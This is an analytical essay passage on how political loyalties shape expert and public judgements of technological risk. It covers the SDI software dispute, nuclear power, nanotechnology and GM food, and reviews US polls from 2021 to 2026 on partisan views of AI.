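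The Soviet Union did not have nearly enough computing equipment to computerise its economy. *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), also by Gerovitch, describes the Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which the state founded in Moscow in 1963 to design the computerised economy. The institute had no computer until 1967, when it received a slow and unreliable one and installed it in a local high school because it had no building of its own. Its first network consisted of two computers, and all of Lithuania had only nine computers in 1968.

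Soviet cybernetics enthusiasts misjudged the bureaucracy as well as the machines. More computers came in the 1970s, but each ministry built its own incompatible system and kept its information to itself. About 4 billion documents a year circulated in the Soviet economy in the early 1970s. By the mid-1980s, after a huge effort at computerisation, the figure was about 800 billion, or 3,000 for every citizen. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start producing an ordinary flat iron. Peters blames the failure of the network projects on unregulated competition among self-interested institutions. The armed forces had helped to defeat an earlier network proposal in 1959 because they did not want to share information with civilian planners.

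Their forecasts erred in the direction that suited them, as the error test would predict of a biased group. But some American officials, with the opposite politics, made the same mistake. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole industries run by self-teaching computers. A 1966 Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) report counted 350 Soviet computer centres that might become nodes in a national network, though few had more than one machine and none belonged to a network. Gerovitch argues that the CIA's analysts mistook the enthusiasts' publicity for government policy. Cold warriors may also have been inclined to believe in a Soviet threat, but Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who knew the subject well and admired Wiener, called the idea of a "cybernetics gap" ridiculous.

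### What Reagan's missile defence had to do

In March 1983 Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which opponents called "Star Wars". A team led by James Fletcher first studied whether such a defence was feasible. The official summary, held by the Reagan Library (2025), lists sensors, beam weapons, conventional weapons, computing and enemy countermeasures among the subjects the team covered.

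The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) describes the task of missile defence. A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, while the missile is hot, fragile and easy to find. It then releases about ten warheads, possibly with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The last chance to stop them comes as they re-enter the atmosphere, and may last 40 seconds.

Hitting missiles while their engines burn requires weapons in orbit, and most of them would be out of range at any given moment. The group assumed each weapon had a range of 2,000 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about 2.5% of the Earth's surface, so if the Soviet Union launched all its missiles from one spot, only 25 of every 1,000 orbiting weapons could reach them. Software would have to handle what engineers called battle management: assigning weapons to targets, telling warheads from decoys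 and checking whether each shot had succeeded.

### Parnas's argument that nobody could trust the software

David Parnas, a prominent software engineer, resigned from the Pentagon's panel on battle management on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays explaining why. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) denies that politics influenced his conclusions. He had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years and had never objected to defence research.

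He began by contrasting software with other engineering. A bridge that holds a 10-tonne lorry and a 12-tonne lorry will also hold an 11-tonne one, because small changes in load cause small changes in strain. But a program may handle 10 and 12 correctly and fail at 11, because an instruction somewhere treats that case differently. A large program has far too many possible states for anyone to test them all. Programmers make software reliable by using it and repairing the faults they find.

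Parnas then argued that missile defence ruled out this remedy. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before a war, and the war would be over before anyone could repair it. The programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet warheads and decoys that the Soviet Union could invalidate when it attacked. The system would run on a network of computers while the enemy was destroying parts of it. The calculations would have strict deadlines, but no one could predict the heaviest load.

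He also doubted the technologies that others hoped would help. The artificial intelligence he had in mind consisted mainly of rules of thumb taken from human experts, and he thought such programs were even less predictable than ordinary ones. "Automatic programming", in which a computer writes the program from a description, would require a description that nobody could supply. Mathematical proof had the same weakness, because a program can be proved to match a specification that is wrong. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines.

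Parnas concluded that no one could ever have good reason to rely on the system, though he did not claim that it would certainly fail. He told The New York Times (1985) that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it". In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) argued that if the United States could not trust the system, it could not give up deterring attack with its own nuclear weapons, and so Reagan's goal was out of reach.

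### The Eastport panel's reply

The panel continued without him and took the name Eastport Study Group. Its members included computer scientists from Princeton, Berkeley and the California Institute of Technology, along with a retired Air Force general and people from industry and the Office of Naval Research. They concluded that the necessary software could be built with technology that engineers could develop in the next several years.

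That verdict depended on abandoning the approach of the contractors who had briefed the panel. They had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an addition costing less than 5% of the total. The panel thought this approach might never produce reliable software at any price. It proposed dividing the defence into small battle groups that could act largely on their own. Two groups might then waste shots on the same missile, but the panel estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20%.

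The panel also used loose coordination to answer Parnas on testing. It agreed that no one could test the whole system short of war, but pointed out that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles. Planners trust those because they can test them one at a time. If 1,000 missiles each have an 80% chance of working and fail independently, the number that work will almost certainly fall between 760 and 840. If the battle groups were equally independent, testing a few would show how the rest would perform.

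The weakness is the assumption that failures are independent. If all 1,000 missiles share a fault that appears only in war, they could all fail together, however well they did in tests. Battle groups running the same software would share its faults and face the same Soviet decoys, so a decoy that fooled one group would probably fool them all. The panel recommended extensive simulation, but the people writing a simulation know no more about an enemy's secret decoys than the people writing the software do.

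The two sides also judged the system against different goals. Parnas asked whether it could meet Reagan's stated goal of making nuclear missiles obsolete. The panel thought the first deployments could, without being nearly perfect, stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners unsure of success, and that by 2000–2010 a better system could deny them any reasonable assurance of it. A defence that stopped 90% of 10,000 warheads would ruin a plan of attack but still let 1,000 through. The panel's conclusion about deterrence is therefore consistent with Parnas's conclusion about protecting cities.

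Political advocates were less careful. In *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the critics of assuming that everything would depend on one software package in a single command centre. This was not true of Parnas, the best-known critic, who had described a network of computers connected to one another and to the weapons.

### Lasers and particle beams

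In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society, which had access to classified research, published its assessment of the beam weapons. The group found that existing lasers and particle beams generally had to improve a hundredfold or more in power or beam quality, and that even an informed decision about their usefulness would take at least a decade of intensive research. The Eastport panel, which worked for the programme, had also ruled out beam weapons for early deployment and preferred projectiles.

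This was a different kind of objection from Parnas's. Engineers can measure a laser's power and see how far it still falls short, but Parnas argued that even a finished system would not give them the evidence they needed.

### Political loyalties in the SDI dispute

Technical and political objections often appeared together. Thousands of American academics pledged in the mid-1980s to refuse SDI money. Their pledge said that no defence could reliably protect the population and warned that a more limited one would escalate the arms race. A survey showing that the same people held both opinions would not show which came first. Supporters of arms control might judge the technology harshly because they disliked the project, but a physicist who had concluded that some missiles would get through would also have a sound reason to oppose it.

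Engineering arguments explain the conclusions of Parnas and the Eastport panel better than party loyalty does. Parnas, a defence consultant, resigned from a defence panel, so his conclusion went against his professional interests. The Pentagon had appointed the Eastport panel, whose favourable conclusion suited the Pentagon but whose criticism of the contractors did not.

Politics had more influence on what counted as success. A White House pamphlet of January 1985, which the Eastport panel quotes, described SDI as research that might strengthen deterrence, a much easier aim than making missiles obsolete. *Future SDI (Strategic Defense Initiative) decision making*, written nearly five years after Reagan's speech, records complaints that deterrence had replaced protecting the population as the main goal. For the cue test, this means a supporter could have gone from "it will protect us" to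 "it will deter them" and felt that nothing had changed, though these documents do not show how many did.

The scrutiny test also applies to the critics, who demanded near-certainty of missile defence but not of existing military systems. Parnas himself wrote that the military software in daily use was probably not correct, and nobody has ever tested the nuclear deterrent at full scale. The different goals justify most of this difference in standards. Deterrence works if an attacker fears that some missiles will get through, but protecting cities requires stopping almost all of them. The demand for near-certainty is harder to justify against the panel's more modest aim.

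### How the technical judgements fared

No country has built the shield that Reagan described. The United States began deploying interceptors in 2004, but only against a small attack by a country such as North Korea. The lack of a full shield is consistent with Parnas's argument but does not prove it, because the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for the project and nobody tested the full software. The Eastport panel's forecast for 2000–2010 did not come true, for the same reasons.

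The physicists' judgement of beam weapons has held up better because it concerned something measurable. An American airborne laser destroyed a missile in a 2010 test, more than two decades after their study, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme the following year.

Parnas's narrower forecasts have a mixed record. He said he did not expect 20 years of research to make the software possible, and by 2005 nobody had shown otherwise. His low opinion of rule-based AI was reasonable, but his wider dismissal of AI has aged badly. He said AI had the same relation to intelligence as artificial flowers have to flowers, but programming agents now write software from descriptions in ordinary language. Computer-checked proofs have also grown far beyond the few hundred lines he knew. Neither advance removes his objection about specifications, because neither a programming agent nor a human programmer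 has access to the design of a decoy that an enemy has kept secret.

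## Nuclear power, nanotechnology and genetically modified food: when views of technological risk divide by politics

Republicans in the United States favour nuclear power more than Democrats do. Many Americans also worry about genetically modified food, but Democrats and Republicans worry about it about equally. Because large companies sell both technologies and few people know much about either, comparing them may show what turns a technology into a party issue, and so when beliefs about AI are likely to follow party lines.

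### Nuclear experts and activists in 1980

In October 1980, a year and a half after a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, researchers sent a questionnaire to the 472 people they judged most influential in American nuclear policy. Cohen and Lichter describe the 274 replies in *Nuclear Power*. The respondents included industry executives, regulators, members of Congress, outside experts and 12 leaders of environmental and anti-nuclear groups. A separate survey covered 279 energy scientists.

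About 95% of both the outside experts and the energy scientists supported nuclear power, and about 70% wanted to develop it rapidly. All 12 activists wanted to stop developing it, and eight wanted to dismantle the existing plants. Of the activists, 83% considered accidental releases of radioactivity a "very serious" problem, compared with no more than 15% of any other group. Most of the activists also rated 11 of the 13 listed problems "very serious". Cohen and Lichter suggest that people who distinguish so little between dangers may fear nuclear power because they oppose it, rather than the reverse.

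The survey cannot establish this. The researchers chose the 12 activists because they led groups of that kind, so their unanimity is unsurprising. Many of the experts had made careers in nuclear research or in firms that served the industry. All the activists called the risks "unacceptable", which is partly a value judgement. Moral considerations were very important to 83% of the activists and 20% of the industry executives.

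Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, turned the suggestion into a general theory. They argued that for some influential groups, concern about nuclear risk was partly a surrogate for criticism of American society, and that journalists' ideology affected their reporting. They had summarised their evidence a year earlier in *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?*, published in The Christian Science Monitor. The 1,000 leading scientists and engineers they polled considered American plants safe by about six to one. But among the experts cited in news stories between 1970 and 1983, critics outnumbered supporters by more than two to one in news magazines and by five to one on television, partly because anti-nuclear scientists were more willing to speak in public.

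*Ideology and Elites Perceptions of the Safety of New Technologies* (Plutzer and colleagues, 1998) tested Rothman and Lichter's expectation that scientists would be free of ideological bias by telephoning random samples of scientists, journalists and federal policymakers. In all three groups, political ideology helped to predict how safe people thought new technologies were. Profession made only a small difference once the researchers had allowed for other characteristics. Journalists' politics therefore cannot fully explain differences in perceived safety, and the majority view among experts may also reflect their politics.

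### How the nuclear forecasts turned out

The 1980 questionnaire also asked for forecasts, which can be compared with what happened. Half the activists expected American energy needs not to grow by 2000. Majorities of every other group expected growth of 50% to 100%, which would have made new reactors look necessary. Energy use grew by about a quarter, roughly midway between the activists' forecast and the low end of everyone else's, so each side erred in the direction that suited it. All 12 activists expected conservation to make a major contribution, and they were largely right, because the economy nearly doubled over the same period. But five of them also expected a major contribution from solar heat, which stayed tiny, and none expected one from nuclear power, which was producing about a fifth of American electricity by 2000.

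The experts' record on accidents is more mixed. A government-sponsored study in 1975 estimated that there would be one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation, and that each would kill about 400 people on average. The Three Mile Island accident happened four years later, when American plants had run for well under 1,000 years in total, and caused perhaps one extra case of cancer. This suggests that the study underestimated how often accidents happen and overestimated how many people they kill, though one accident is too little evidence to be sure of either.

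Those figures come from a chapter also called *Nuclear Power* by the physicist Bernard Cohen, who campaigned for the technology and presents the dispute as one between scientists and political activists. He describes what looks like a failure of the scrutiny test. In 1970–71, crude small-scale experiments suggested that the emergency cooling system in reactors might not work, and anti-nuclear groups publicised the result widely. By 1979 much better tests had shown that the system worked well, but he kept meeting activists who had never heard of them. Yet Cohen also applies a double standard. He faults reporters for listening to the few scientists who thought radiation more dangerous than the consensus held, then argues that low doses are mostly harmless and may even do people good.

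### Party views of nuclear power since the 1970s

Until 1977, polls found that 70% to 80% of Americans supported nuclear energy. By the mid-to-late 1980s, some polls found support below 40%. *Nuclear Cognition* (De Kirby and Nordhaus, 2022), written for the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, argues that political elites divided over the technology first and the public followed. The division was sharpest among educated and politically engaged people, who are most likely to know which position their side takes.

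Most people had no firm opinion on nuclear power. In a 2012 survey that de Kirby and Nordhaus cite, "unsure" was more than twice as common as any other answer. In another survey, 56% of Americans thought nuclear energy was at least a moderate cause of climate change, although reactors emit no greenhouse gases while operating. The people most worried about the climate were the least likely to support nuclear power, and some of them may have been simply mistaken about its emissions.

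Support has since recovered in both parties. According to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), the share of Americans who favour more plants rose from 43% to 59% in five years, with increases of 16 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. Newer polls include Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), a March survey by Pew Research Center (2026) on which Kennedy and Kikuchi reported, and ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026). The size of the party gap depends heavily on the question:

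| Question | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build more nuclear plants (Pew Research Center, 2025) | 69% | 52% | 17 |
| Put more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup, March 2026) | 52% | 42% | 10 |
| Build a nuclear plant in your area (Gallup, March 2026) | 59% | 40% | 19 |
| Federal government should encourage nuclear power (Kennedy and Kikuchi, March 2026) | 54% | 38% | 16 |
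| Convert retired coal plants to nuclear (ecoAmerica, 2026) | 78% | 74% | 4 |

The last question, from an advocacy group, mentioned cleaner and more reliable energy, which probably raised support and narrowed the partisan gap. The partisan gap on whether the government should encourage nuclear power has grown from 10 points in 2022 to 16. Gender still divides opinion more than party does. In Pew's 2025 survey, 74% of men and 44% of women favoured more nuclear plants, a gap of 30 points.

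Politicians of both parties now back nuclear power. President Trump has issued four executive orders to expand it, and the Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* (2025) reports that Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, discussed new plants with him. The cue test is inconclusive here because voters also had new reasons of their own to support nuclear power, as electricity prices had risen and technology companies wanted power for data centres. Democrats' support for government encouragement of nuclear power rose between 2022 and 2023, before Trump's orders.

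Party cues are more likely to have shaped views of wind power. Trump has attacked it for years, and in Gallup's 2026 poll only 22% of Republicans wanted more emphasis on it, compared with 81% of Democrats. Pew also found that a decreasing share of Republicans think wind and solar power are better for the environment than other sources. This factual belief has become less common even though wind turbines have not become dirtier. But some Republicans may have changed their minds because they learned more about the drawbacks of wind farms, and polls alone cannot distinguish this from following Trump.

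### The nanotechnology experiment

Nuclear power had been in the news for decades before most of these surveys, so those surveys cannot show how opinions first formed. Researchers could study this with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre, because few Americans in the 2000s knew much about it. Those who said they did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks, so some researchers expected support to grow as the public learned more, an idea known as the familiarity hypothesis.

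Kahan and four colleagues tested the familiarity hypothesis in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), published in *Nature Nanotechnology*. They gave some of their 1,862 participants balanced information about the possible risks and benefits, gave the others none, and compared how the two groups weighed the risks against the benefits. If the hypothesis were right, the informed group should have been more favourable overall.

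They also placed each participant on two scales, based on how far the person agreed with a series of statements. One scale runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and includes a statement that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights. The other runs from individualism to communitarianism and includes a statement that the government interferes too much in everyday life. According to cultural cognition, the theory behind the scales, people accept or dismiss evidence of danger in ways that support their view of how society should be organised. On this account, someone who prizes free enterprise has a reason to doubt dangers that would justify restricting it, while someone who thinks industry produces unjust inequality has a reason to believe in them.

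The information divided people rather than making them more favourable overall. Compared with participants who had read nothing, hierarchical and individualistic people who read the balanced account were more inclined to think the benefits outweighed the risks, while egalitarian and communitarian readers were more inclined to think the reverse, so the two groups ended up with opposite views. Informed liberals and conservatives also moved apart, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*. Kahan and colleagues concluded that familiarity had not caused the favourable opinions in earlier polls, and that people whose values already disposed them to like new technology were more likely both to have read about nanotechnology and to approve of it.

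This result is weaker evidence of bias than Kahan's later work with number tables, because nobody could check whether the answers here were right. Readers of a balanced account have to decide how much weight to give each half, and like Ana and Ben, they can disagree without reasoning badly. Still, the experiment shows that political and cultural priors can shape a belief about risk within minutes.

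Critics have also objected to the scales because someone who agrees that the government interferes too much has already expressed a view about regulation. It is therefore not very informative that the same person dislikes claims that would lead to more regulation. The Cultural Cognition Project accepts that researchers could use party and left–right ideology instead, and regards these as other measures of the same predisposition. That is a fair defence of the measurement, but it leaves less reason to call the predisposition cultural rather than political. In the 1990s the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that earlier scales of this kind accounted for only a small part of the differences in how people perceive risks.

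John Gastil, one of the experimenters, thought it fair to anticipate that once nanotechnology became more prominent, it might divide people as nuclear power and climate change had. It never became prominent, and although manufacturers now use nanomaterials in products such as sunscreen, neither American party has made an issue of them. An experiment in which readers divide over a balanced account of a technology therefore doesn't establish that the public will divide over it too.

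### Genetically modified food and 16 other issues

GM food did become prominent, and campaigners fought for years over whether it was safe and whether companies should have to label it. In a 2015 Pew comparison, 88% of American scientists but only 37% of the public thought it was safe to eat. Many commentators assumed that its doubters, like those of nuclear power, were mostly on the left.

Kahan, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, pointed to Pew's further analysis of survey data, in which political ideology did little to explain opinions of genetically modified (GM) food. Discover Magazine's *Do liberals oppose genetically modified organisms more than conservatives?* reached the same conclusion from an older national survey, mostly carried out in 2006, but added that opinion might still divide if political leaders took sides.

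The broadest comparison is in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, by Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres. They asked two samples of Americans, of 691 and 1,018 people, how much they agreed with 17 statements on scientific subjects that a separate group had described as politically divisive. The table shows correlations for five of the beliefs. In the party columns, a negative number means Democrats were closer to the scientific view, and a positive number means Republicans were.

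| Belief | Party, sample 1 | Party, sample 2 | Science knowledge, sample 1 | Science knowledge, sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | −0.45 | −0.27 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Evolution | −0.28 | −0.16 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Safety of vaccines | −0.12 | −0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Safety of nuclear power | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Safety of GM food | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

In the first sample, party accounts for about 20% of the variation in belief about global warming, less than 1% of the variation in views of nuclear power and almost none of the variation in views of GM food. These shares are the squares of the correlations. Knowledge of basic scientific facts predicted people's views of GM food better than party did.

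Climate change is therefore a poor model for scientific disputes in general. Only two of the 17 beliefs, those about global warming and whether biological sex is strictly binary, had at least a moderate link with politics in both samples. Pennycook and colleagues argue that researchers have generalised from a few unusually partisan subjects. The claim that better reasoners are more partisan has the same weakness. More careful thinkers leaned in opposite directions depending on their party on only three subjects (global warming, evolution and the Big Bang), and only in the second sample. Across all the subjects, careful thinking usually went with the scientific view in both parties.

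A weakness of the second sample is that nearly half its members failed attention checks. Pennycook and colleagues kept them in and report that the correlations were much the same without them. Opinions on most of the 17 subjects varied widely within each party, so a low correlation does not mean that people agree.

### What makes a technology a party issue

Three conditions could explain why nuclear power divided the parties and GM food did not: party leaders take opposite sides on a technology, accepting that it is dangerous implies a need for more regulation, and people see it as enriching a group they already distrust, such as large corporations.

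The influence of regulation has experimental support. In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan and colleagues asked American and English adults to assess a study of climate change. Beforehand, some read about geoengineering (using technology to counteract warming) and others read a call for tighter emissions limits. People with opposed worldviews disagreed less about whether the study was sound if they had read about geoengineering. Both groups assessed the same study and only the remedy it seemed to support differed, so the experiment comes close to isolating the remedy's effect on how people scrutinize evidence.

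The evidence on profit is mostly historical. Bernard Cohen complained that the public saw the nuclear dispute as one between environmentalists and big business, and that the actress Jane Fonda refused to debate nuclear scientists because she regarded corporate executives as her opponents. That view of the dispute would have attracted people who disliked corporations, whatever they thought of reactors.

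Opponents of GM food wanted new rules, and their chief target was Monsanto, a very large company. GM food still did not divide the parties, so conflict over profit and regulation is not enough to cause a partisan split. The clearest difference from nuclear power is that Democratic and Republican leaders never took opposite positions on whether GM food was safe. Anger at technology companies and calls for AI regulation could therefore both be widespread without Democrats and Republicans coming to hold different beliefs about AI.

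A comparison of so few technologies cannot prove that leaders cause the division. Politicians may instead be following voters who already disagree along party lines. The nuclear case offers some evidence against this, because elites divided before the public did. But that chronology comes from de Kirby and Nordhaus, who advise the nuclear industry's supporters to win over opinion leaders.

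## What polls show about party and beliefs about AI, 2021 to September 2026

In 2021, when Pew Research Center first asked Americans how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. By 2025 the parties were equally worried, and in several 2026 polls Democrats were more pessimistic. The current gap between the parties depends heavily on the question. In one survey from early 2026, it ranged from zero to 65 percentage points. Most of these polls measure feelings about AI or trust in the people who run it, and few measure what people think it can do.

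### How the parties changed places

Pew asks people whether the increased use of AI makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) compares the parties, counting independents with the party they lean towards. The Republican figure for 2021 is approximate and is based on Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*, which puts the Republican lead that year at about 15 points.

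| More concerned than excited | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% |

McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 52% of the public as a whole were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same share as in 2023. The national figure barely moved between those years, although Republicans became less worried and Democrats more so.

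Several polls from 2026 found that Democrats were less positive about AI than Republicans. Harris, a polling company, asks Americans each year to rate the reputations of 100 well-known companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*. In the 2026 poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April Fox News poll in which 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. The polling company YouGov found in February that Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to trust AI.

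### Why the gap depends on the question

Other surveys from the same period found almost no difference between the parties. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults conducted for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. In that survey, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, while 27% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans expected it to have large benefits.

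The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and surveyed most of them again in June and July. In the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, research analyst Shawn Patterson says that demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue", because majorities in both parties think the government has done too little. The parties still differed in the first survey, when 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans held that view. That 24-point gap is larger than the 17-point gap between the parties on building nuclear plants in 2025.

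The results by party in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), together with the center's question about Kamala Harris, show how much the gap varies among largely the same people:

| Answer | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for medical research | Feb–March | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| AI will be bad for the United States | June–July | 41% | 36% | 5 |
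| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | June–July | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| AI will be bad for jobs | June–July | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| AI will be bad for the environment | June–July | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Feb–March | 73% | 8% | 65 |

With samples of this size, the margin of error on a party gap is roughly 7 points, so the difference over harm to the country could be chance, but the difference over the environment is too large to be chance. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the environment before anyone built a data centre for AI, and answers to a question about both subjects reflect that older disagreement. Similarly, Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to widen the gap between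 rich and poor countries. The parties have no similar history of conflict over medical research.

Answers to the question about Harris mostly reflect views of Harris and Trump. Even so, the 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight policy areas Annenberg asked about. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. Answers about whether the government has done too little also partly reflect views of politicians, since Trump heads the government in 2026.

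Wording can also make Democrats look more favourable than Republicans. When Eom and colleagues asked about federal funding for AI research, 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were in favour. The question concerns public spending on science, which Democrats tend to like more. Eom and colleagues had also described AI to everyone, mentioning photo applications, film recommendations and medical research. These respondents may have thought less about technology billionaires or the president than people simply asked for their opinion of AI.

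The answers a poll offers also affect its results. Fox News asked voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. An NBC News poll a month earlier had Republicans ahead by 20% to 19% (The Washington Times, 2026). Most voters in the NBC poll chose neither party, with 33% saying neither was up to the job and 24% seeing little difference between them. The two polls differ in the same way on AI itself, which 43% viewed favourably in the Fox poll and 26% in the NBC poll. Nearly everyone in the Fox poll gave a favourable or unfavourable opinion, while more than a quarter of voters in the NBC poll gave neither.

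Pew's long-running question has its own weakness, because it measures the balance between concern and excitement. Someone who is both very worried and very hopeful about AI should answer "equally", and so should someone who feels little of either. If the first person loses hope, they become "more concerned than excited" without being any more worried. The question therefore cannot show whether Democrats came to see more danger in AI or less promise. Eom and colleagues asked about risks and benefits separately, so their near-zero gaps are better evidence about risk beliefs. They report similar trends in their 2022 survey and conclude that AI is not a polarised issue.

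### What people think AI can do

People can fear a crude AI system as well as a powerful one, so pollsters have to ask about capability beliefs directly. In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 American citizens whether AI currently thinks better or worse than various people. Compared with the average person, 33% said better and 29% said worse. The figures were 52% and 19% for Donald Trump, and 51% and 17% for Joe Biden. Democrats and Republicans were both much more likely to say that AI was smarter than members of the other party than to say it was smarter than members of their own.

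AI's abilities are the same whichever politician it is compared with, so the differences between these answers reflect opinions of the politicians. Some people were probably expressing party loyalty rather than a considered view. Others may sincerely think that Trump or Biden reasons poorly, in which case their answer is logical. A poll that asked only about Trump would make Democrats seem more confident in AI than Republicans, and a poll that asked only about Biden would suggest the reverse.

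The parties may really differ in how capable they think AI is. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rank AI above most of the public figures on YouGov's list; the exceptions were Trump, JD Vance and Elon Musk. This is only slight evidence that Republicans think AI is more capable, because the list also included Democratic politicians and others whom Republicans may not admire. YouGov also found that Republicans use AI more and that heavy users rate its reasoning more highly, so experience could explain some of the difference. But in Annenberg's summer survey, 17% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats used AI almost every day, which suggests that experience explains little of it.

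YouGov's questions about particular kinds of reasoning are more useful because they leave out politicians. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% of Americans thought AI was better than people and 18% thought it was worse. They were nearly evenly divided on complex reasoning, and more of them favoured people on creative questions. Eom and colleagues asked questions with correct answers. About two-thirds of their respondents knew that AI may give a wrong answer when asked for a fact, and a similar share rejected the claim that a system with an internet connection never makes things up. Breaking down answers to such questions by party would show whether one side overrates today's systems and the other underrates them. Pollsters could also pay respondents for correct answers, which would reduce the number who answer out of party loyalty.

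Forecasts of when AI will match people can also be checked, but this takes longer. *High-level machine intelligence* describes an American survey from before ChatGPT in which the public's answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outdo the typical person at almost all economically useful tasks by 2026. In a separate study, the median AI expert put the 50% point at 2061. AI systems in 2026 are still weaker than people at work that depends on judgement, so the public's date was too early, but it may turn out to be closer than the experts'. The forecasts differed most clearly between laypeople and specialists. In the American survey, people with degrees in computer science or engineering gave somewhat later dates than everyone else.

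### Jobs and the four groups of beliefs

Pollsters ask about job loss more than any other consequence of AI. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Annenberg's first survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their own job or some of their hours.

These answers about jobs are a poor guide to how capable respondents think AI is. Republicans expect AI to do less harm to employment than Democrats do, even though they may think it somewhat more capable. Those views are consistent if Republicans expect AI to make workers more productive, or expect new jobs to replace the old ones. Democrats may think AI is less capable but that employers are more willing to use it to cut costs.

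Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues examined these chains of reasoning in a *Public Opinion Quarterly* study, first released as *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect wages, hiring, prices and product quality, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people who answer a set of questions similarly. They did not define the groups beforehand by age, income or party.

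*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes four groups: "complementers" think AI will make workers more capable, "substituters" think it will replace them, "skeptics" doubt it will have its promised effects, and "uncertains" do not know what to expect. Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and restrictions on immigration. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) explains that people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses, while the more optimistic preferred helping workers adapt, such as through retraining.

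Borwein and colleagues found that these beliefs already divided voters along party lines, and they warn that politicians could easily exploit the division. That warning is a weaker guide to 2026 for two reasons. They surveyed people in November 2023, when Republicans were the more worried party in Pew's surveys, so the link with party may not run in the same direction now. The substituters' preferences also cut across the usual American divide, since Republicans are keener on restricting immigration and Democrats on taxing and regulating business. Moreover, a single survey cannot show whether people's views of AI influenced their vote or their party influenced their views of AI.

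The distinction between skeptics and substituters is still useful. Both groups may tell a pollster that they dislike AI, but skeptics think it will do less than its makers promise, while substituters think it will be capable enough to take people's jobs. A party could become more hostile to AI by gaining either kind of voter, but the two groups would shift its beliefs about AI's capability in opposite directions.

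### Evidence from other countries

If left and right disagreed about AI because of something basic in their outlook, the disagreement should appear in many countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, looked for it in a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, which varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg compared choices across many pairs to estimate how much each feature mattered.

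Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. People on the left and right did not differ in the kind of regulation they preferred or in how strongly they thought AI needs it. People who saw AI as risky supported regulation more and were more inclined to put safety first.

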